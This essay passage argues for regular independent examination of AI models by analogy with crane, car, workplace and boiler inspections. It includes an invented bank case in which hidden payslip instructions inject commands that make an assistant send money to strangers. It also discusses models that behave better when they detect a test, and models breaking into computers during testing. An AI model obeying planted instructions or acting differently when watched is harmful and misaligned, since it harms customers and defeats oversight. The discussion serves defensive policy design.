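A British examiner reports the defect but doesn't formally order anyone to stop, because the law then forbids the employer to use the equipment. Just as an in-house examiner needs the authority to stop a crane, an AI developer should have somebody on duty at all hours who can switch off a tool without asking the sales department.

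Giving outside AI examiners the same power over a whole model is riskier. Suppose examiners carry out 40 examinations a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a serious defect. The chance of at least one mistaken stop is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If examiners mistakenly stop one bank's tool, customers can use the website instead, but mistakenly stopping Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, could interrupt work in hospitals and power companies.

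It would make sense to divide the power between the examiner and a public authority. The examiner could stop a separate part, such as a tool or a type of account, with a notice that takes effect as soon as the dutyholder receives it. Withdrawing the whole model would need a decision by the public authority, which would have perhaps 48 hours to confirm or cancel the withdrawal. If the examiner reported an imminent risk of mass casualties, the model could stay off during those 48 hours.

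The European Commission already has the public half of this power, because it can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. It may begin with what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This procedure would have suited the June dispute well, since Anthropic was willing to train a new classifier. Illinois can seek fines but cannot withdraw a model.

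### Contesting a finding

LOLER provides no appeal against an examiner's opinion, but an owner can appeal to a tribunal against a government inspector's notice, normally within 21 days. An appeal suspends a notice that only requires an improvement by a certain date, while a notice that prohibits a dangerous activity stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. The same rule would work for AI, because a developer with a good case could put off fixing a lesser defect until the tribunal decided, without anyone facing serious danger.

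European law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts against its model, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission must also give its exact reasons. Anthropic got neither that time to respond nor exact reasons in June, although it had said publicly that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

If a developer says that a finding is wrong, the examiner should repeat the test with the developer watching, and a second examiner should repeat it with neither of them present. If the developer accepts the result but thinks it too minor to matter, the pass mark in the examination scheme should determine whether it matters. Anthropic argued in June that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. There would have been much less to argue about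 if a scheme had stated in advance what attackers may succeed at and how often.

Developers can also dispute the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint that Anthropic had told Congress its models' break-ins during testing were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. A misconfigured test gave the models internet access, but a safe model would not have broken into strangers' computers just because it could reach them. Correcting the configuration would therefore have left part of the defect in place. An examiner should record every cause that needs a remedy, even if removing any one of them would have prevented the incident.

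The developer should be able to correct errors without rewriting the examiner's conclusion. METR handled this well in its review of Anthropic's February report. When Anthropic planned changes in response to the criticism, METR updated its review to account for them. It published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had first thought and what changed its mind.

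### What a re-examination must show

A developer that has repaired a defect will want to show that the original attack no longer works. This is necessary but easy to achieve, so the examiner should also try versions of the attack that the developer has not seen, and ask someone who has not seen the repair to invent new ones.

Even a filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts can fail against someone who keeps trying. The developer can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts. Anthropic says that what gets past its new classifier may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The re-examination should therefore count how often a persistent attacker gets something useful before the developer stops him.

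The examiner must also check whether the repair caused new problems. A stricter filter may block doctors' questions about poisons, and further training can make a model worse at something unrelated. The prompt-by-prompt comparison with the last examined version will catch some of this. Finally, the examiner must confirm that customers get the repaired version, since a developer may fix the main service and forget an older app that still uses the faulty filter.

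### From finding to return to service at a bank

The following case is invented. A bank's AI assistant can read payslips that customers upload with a loan application, and it can transfer money between accounts. An examiner uploads payslips that contain instructions in white text, invisible to a human reader. In 12 of 400 trials, or 3 per cent, the assistant follows the instructions and sends money to a stranger. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 5.2 per cent.

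The examiner grades this as an imminent risk of serious harm, because anyone could circulate a doctored payslip template and customers could lose their savings. She calls the bank and the developer at eleven. By noon the bank has switched off the transfer tool, and customers must use the ordinary payments page. The assistant still answers questions and prepares loan applications.

That afternoon the bank searches its records and finds three suspicious transfers, which it refunds. On Wednesday the examiner sends her written report to the bank, the developer and the regulator, with the hidden text in a sealed annex. The developer warns 11 other banks that use the same model. Two of them find that the attack works on their assistants too and switch off their transfer tools.

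The bank considers going back to the assistant's previous version, but the examiner tries the attack on that version and succeeds in 9 of 400 trials. On Friday the bank contests the grade, arguing that few customers would upload a document from a stranger. A second examiner reproduces the attack, the regulator points to the three refunds, and the tool stays off.

The repair takes nine days. The developer adds a filter that looks for hidden instructions in documents. The bank also changes its software so that no transfer goes through until the customer has confirmed the amount and recipient in the banking app. The assistant can't skip this step, even if a payslip contains instructions to do so.

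The re-examination takes another week. The original attack produces no unconfirmed transfers in 3,000 trials, which puts the rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A colleague who hasn't seen the repair writes new attacks. The filter misses 4 per cent of them, but none of those moves money without confirmation. The filter also rejects 1.5 per cent of genuine payslips, which is within the scheme's 2 per cent limit.

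The examiner then asks 200 volunteers to use the new confirmation screen, and 14 approve a payment to the wrong person without reading the screen. The bank enlarges the recipient's name and adds a one-hour delay for payments to anyone new. In a second trial with 200 different volunteers, two make the same mistake, and both notice in time to cancel.

The bank first restores the tool for one customer in 20, with a limit of $200 a day. After two weeks without a wrongful transfer, it restores the tool for everyone at the normal limit. The examiner's new report identifies the repaired version by its hashes and sets the next examination of the document filter for three months later.

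## Whether recurring inspections prevent harm, and how far that carries over to AI

In the invented bank example, the examination prevented further thefts because the examiner found a defect, the bank had to switch off the transfer tool, and the repair worked. Studies of real inspections of workplaces, cars and steamboats have found effects ranging from a clear reduction in harm to no detectable reduction. No examination regime for AI models has run long enough for a similar study.

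### Workplaces chosen at random

California's workplace safety agency picks some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Random selection matters because inspectors otherwise tend to go where somebody has complained or been hurt, and those firms would have had more injuries anyway.

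After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 per cent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The average claim therefore cost about 18 per cent less, so the inspections probably prevented some serious injuries as well as minor ones. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

The researchers did not know which firms the agency had drawn from, so they matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region rather than using a random comparison group. The US Department of Labor's review, published under the same title, therefore rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate, though injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study measured the effect of only one unexpected inspection, so it can't show what a second or third would add. Because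 inspectors could fine employers, fear of a penalty may explain part of the improvement.

### Cars

Periodic car inspection is closer to thorough examination, because a trained person checks the same brakes, tyres and lights at fixed intervals and the owner has to repair what fails. The evidence that car inspection prevents crashes is much weaker.

*Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* (Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues, 2021) reviews six studies, of which only Fosser's 1992 Norwegian study was an experiment. Fosser randomly assigned 46,000 cars to an inspection every year for three years, 46,000 to a single inspection, and 112,000 to none. The inspected cars were in better condition, but the three groups had similar crash rates over four years. Norwegian officials also checked up to 20 per cent of vehicles a year at the roadside, which may have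 hidden some of the benefit of periodic inspection.

Christensen and Elvik (2007) compared crash rates before and after inspection for 253,000 Norwegian cars. Crash rates rose slightly after inspection, even though cars with defects crashed more often and inspection greatly reduced the number of defects. Christensen and Elvik suggest that people drive more carefully when they know their brakes are poor, and less carefully once a garage has fixed them. Another possible explanation is that careless people both neglect their cars and drive badly, so repairing the car does not improve their driving.

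New Jersey stopped requiring safety inspections in August 2010. To estimate the effect, Hoagland and Woolley (2018), in *It's No Accident*, built a "synthetic New Jersey" from states that kept inspections, weighted to match New Jersey's earlier death rates. For yearly deaths in crashes involving car failure, most of the weight went to Massachusetts, Virginia and Rhode Island. If inspections had been saving lives, deaths in the real New Jersey should have risen above those in the synthetic one, but by 2015 they had not done so significantly. Deaths from car failure are rare, though, so a small increase could have gone undetected.

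*Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen* (Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues, 2023) matched each of 72,089 Danish cars that had crashed with five similar cars. Overall, the crashed cars had not gone longer since their last inspection than the others, although they should have if dangerous wear builds up between inspections. But the study covered only owners who obeyed the inspection rules, and the registration numbers of about a third of the crashed vehicles were missing. Inspections could also be useful even if the date of the last one made no difference, because owners who know that an inspection is coming may keep their cars in good order all the time.

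A later American study, *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2023), reached a different conclusion. It used data from all 50 states for 1980 to 2015 and estimated that states with inspections had 5.5 per cent fewer road deaths per registered vehicle (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 10.6 per cent). *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* (CITA, 2023) gives a lower estimate of 2.8 per cent for 1975 to 2018, with an interval that reaches zero. CITA is an international association of vehicle inspection bodies and helped to support the research.

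How much inspections can help depends on how many crashes are due to defects. Olesen and colleagues cite American studies that found defects contributed to about 3 per cent of fatal crashes. If that is also true in states without inspections, even perfect inspections could not cut deaths by 5.5 per cent. But estimates for developed countries range from 3 to 19 per cent of crashes, and police at the scene may miss many defects.

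A small benefit would also be very hard to detect. If inspections prevented 1.5 per cent of all crashes, a trial with two equal groups would need about 70,000 crashes in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Neither inspected group in Fosser's experiment had even that many cars. The studies that found no effect are therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a small one.

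Inspection may matter more for lorries. *Effects on accidents of technical inspections of heavy goods vehicles in Norway* (Elvik, 2022) found that a 20 per cent increase in inspections was associated with 4 to 6 per cent fewer accidents, and a 20 per cent decrease with 5 to 8 per cent more. This is a correlation, so other changes at the same time may explain it.

### Steamboats and other boilers

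The United States tried two inspection laws for steamboat boilers, and only the second seems to have worked. Under the 1838 law, an inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that owners paid him per visit, and the law didn't specify what he should check. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Under the 1852 law, the government paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time and had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

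*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) calculates the rate of boiler explosions on western rivers per person-mile travelled by passengers and crew. The 1838 law had no measurable effect on this rate. After the 1852 law, it fell from 7.9 explosions per billion person-miles in 1852 to 2.2 in 1853.

Inspection can't explain all of this decline. The rate had already fallen by about 90 per cent since 1825. Shortly before 1852, many boats had acquired better water gauges and pumps that kept boilers full while docked. The 1852 law also required locked safety valves and allowed inspectors to license engineers. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and estimated that, without the law, the rate would have been 9.5 in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years, so the law's apparent benefit shrank from 77 to 42 per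 cent.

Raw counts of explosions are even less informative. Britain's recorded deaths from boiler explosions more than tripled between the 1840s and the 1860s, even though private inspection began in between. Recorded deaths rose partly because boilers became more common and records improved. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) gives an inspection company's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in the previous year, but calculating the risk would require the number of boilers in use.

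The benefits of inspection can also level off. Aldrich (2007) concludes in *Running Out of Steam* that federal inspectors sharply reduced defects in American locomotives through the 1920s, at high cost, but that safety stopped improving after 1932.

### What the successful regimes had in common

Inspection prevents harm when the harm comes from defects an inspector could detect, the inspector detects them, and someone is then required to fix them. The regimes above differ on all three conditions.

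| Regime | Harm comes from detectable defects | Inspectors find them | Somebody must act | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | Partly | Probably many | Yes, or risk a fine | 9.5% fewer injuries |
| Steamboats, 1838 law | Often | Seldom | Weak enforcement | None |
| Steamboats, 1852 law | Often | More often, through the pressure test | Yes, on the inspector's order | Large fall, partly from other causes |
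| Norwegian cars | Seldom | Yes | Yes | None detected |

A failure on any one condition can undo success on the others, because the effects multiply:

share of harm prevented = share due to detectable defects × share of those found in time × share of those fixed

Suppose that half the harm from an AI model comes from detectable defects, and that examiners find 56 per cent of them, like the ultrasonic inspectors in HSE's trial. The Belfer Center's researchers found a specific public response to only 14 per cent of significant findings about AI models. If companies fixed only that share, examinations would prevent about 4 per cent of the harm. Examiners who found 80 per cent of the defects would raise this to 6 per cent, while a legal duty that got 90 per cent of findings fixed would raise it from 4 to 25 per cent. Even if companies also fix some defects without announcing it, a legal duty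 to fix them could easily prevent more harm than a better test.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the kind of harm. An examiner can find a defect like Anthropic's filter gap, which went unnoticed for eleven months. But a fraudster who asks a chatbot to improve the grammar of a polite business letter hasn't exploited any defect, so an examination would do little to stop him, just as a vehicle inspection does little to stop a dangerous driver.

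The formula leaves out what people do because they expect an inspection. A car owner can replace worn tyres the week before a test, but Californian firms didn't know when an inspector would come. Unannounced checks of an AI service could similarly encourage a company to keep its safeguards working all year.

### Faults that appear suddenly

Corrosion usually takes years to weaken a boiler, and engineers can measure how fast it advances. But an AI model can become dangerous within an hour, so examinations at fixed intervals can't be enough without others ahead of schedule.

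Steamboat boilers could also fail suddenly. Many exploded at or near the dock because the engine drove the water pump. When the engine stopped, the pump stopped too, but the fire kept burning, so the water level fell and the metal overheated. A yearly inspection could not have caught this as it happened, but a pump with its own power supply prevented it. The bank's confirmation screen protects against new tricks in a similar way.

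The 1852 pressure test also shows that an examiner can do useful work before anyone fully understands how things fail. The test provided a safety margin by putting each boiler under more pressure than it would normally bear. An AI examiner could likewise give test attackers more time and computing power than real attackers are likely to have. But a 50% margin would be too small, because a new attack method can achieve many times more with the same time and computing power.

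### One defect in every copy

If examiners miss a crack in one crane, the other cranes on the site may still be sound, but a defect in an AI model is usually present wherever people use that version.

If each of 1,000 cranes has an independent 5 per cent chance of a defect that its examiner missed, about 50 will have one, and the number will almost certainly be between 30 and 70. If 1,000 companies use the same version of a model, and that version has a 5 per cent chance of a missed defect, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them has the defect and a 5 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is 50 in both cases, but an insurer can plan for 50 separate accidents much more easily than for 1,000 at once.

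Examination also costs less per user because one examination covers every copy of a model. Danish owners pay about €85 million a year for 1.28 million inspections of cars and vans, or about €67 each. A $1 million examination of a model with 100 million users would cost one cent per user. Repairs are easier too, because a developer can fix every hosted copy at nearly the same time, while a carmaker has to persuade each owner to visit a garage. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day.

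A bad repair spreads just as quickly, so a developer should normally release repairs to a small share of users first, unless the original defect is too dangerous to leave in place. A hospital could also keep a second system from another developer in reserve.

### Tests that change the behaviour

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, whereas a crane responds to an examiner's test load as it would to ordinary cargo. This objection has the weakest answer, because repeating the same kind of test can produce the same misleading result.

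Examiners of AI models can repeat a test exactly, whereas a crane examiner who loads a hook until it bends can't test the same hook undamaged again. They can save a conversation just before the model acts, then run it a thousand times from that point. The model has no memory of the earlier runs unless someone gives it one. If it steals money 2 per cent of the time when the account belongs to "Test User" and 9 per cent when it belongs to "Margaret Hill", the name "Test User" has probably revealed that the situation is a test.

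Replays can show which clues the model responds to, but not whether the examiner has removed them all, so records of real use are still necessary.

### Attackers who keep looking

Unlike rust, people who want to misuse a model look for its weaknesses, and they have more time than an examiner. Suppose a particular flaw takes an average of 10,000 hours of searching to find, with the same chance of success in each hour. An examiner who searches for 1,000 hours has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding it (1 − e^(−0.1)). Attackers who search for a total of 100,000 hours after the model's release are almost certain to find it.

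The examiner can narrow the gap by running many automated attackers at once. One hundred automated attackers, each as good as a human and working for 1,000 hours, would match the human attackers' total. Attackers can automate their search too, but the examiner can start earlier, switch filters off one at a time and read the model's reasoning. Even so, a clean report shows only how much the examiner searched without finding a flaw. The developer should also pay outsiders who report flaws, and fix those flaws between examinations.

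Equipment rules have had to deal with deliberate interference before. The 1852 law required a safety valve in a locked case because people tampered with valves to raise the pressure. But an engineer who overloaded a valve stood near the boiler, while someone who attacks a model can be in another country and risks much less.

### Standards without a long failure record

The pass marks for crane ropes come from many years of use and failure. Nobody has similar records showing how often a model may fail a hacking or fraud test before it causes a disaster, so an AI examiner's report should explain the judgement behind each pass mark.

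Early boiler inspectors didn't have good records either. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments for the US government, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the theory that water in a boiler could break down into explosive gas. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and confusion about the causes of explosions continued. Thirty years later, the Leicester jury still blamed an explosion on gas formed this way. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than the inspection laws.

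AI researchers can gather evidence faster than the boiler engineers could, because they can copy a model, damage one safeguard and measure what happens without harming anyone. Examiners could set better pass marks only if companies shared their results, including failures. These experiments won't produce a record of rare catastrophes, so pass marks for the worst dangers will remain uncertain and should leave a wide safety margin.

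### When a clean report makes people careless

An examination can increase harm if people trust its result too much. In an earlier example, examiners reduced a model's chance of having a serious defect from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent. If customers respond to the clean report by giving the model more than 2.1 times as much dangerous work, expected harm rises. A hospital might, for instance, stop having a pharmacist check the model's prescriptions.

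The rise in crashes after Norwegian inspections may be an example of this effect, although Christensen and Elvik couldn't observe whether drivers became less careful. Developers might also relax and do less of their own testing because an outsider will test the model later.

Some of this is avoidable. Inspectors should report "no serious defect found in these uses, with this much testing", and regulators should forbid companies from advertising a model as "certified safe". But many people will hear only that the model passed, so a company that relies on human checks should have to keep them until someone has tested what happens without them.

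### The cost to small developers

The lowest estimate for an outside audit is $300,000, which is 15 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.06 per cent for one that earns $500 million. Large developers could therefore benefit from a rule requiring examinations that their smaller competitors can't afford.

The California study found no detectable damage to the inspected firms, but it left out firms with fewer than ten employees, and the government paid the inspectors. An AI developer that had to pay for its own examination could be much worse off, so the study does not settle this concern.

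Exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a team of ten can release a model that helps people make weapons. The duty to have a system examined should depend on what it can do and how many people it could harm. HSE's fenced robot is a useful precedent, since it probably needs no thorough examination whatever the size of the company that owns it. A small business that rents a model could rely on the developer's report for the weights and pay only to have its own instructions, tools and permissions examined.

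The government could pay part of the examination bill for a small developer with a dangerous model. Western steamboat owners asked for public payment before the 1852 law, and public payment also meant that inspectors no longer depended on owners for fees. A public fund for AI examinations could similarly lower developers' costs and make examiners less dependent on them, although taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for the examination of a product that its developer could choose not to release.
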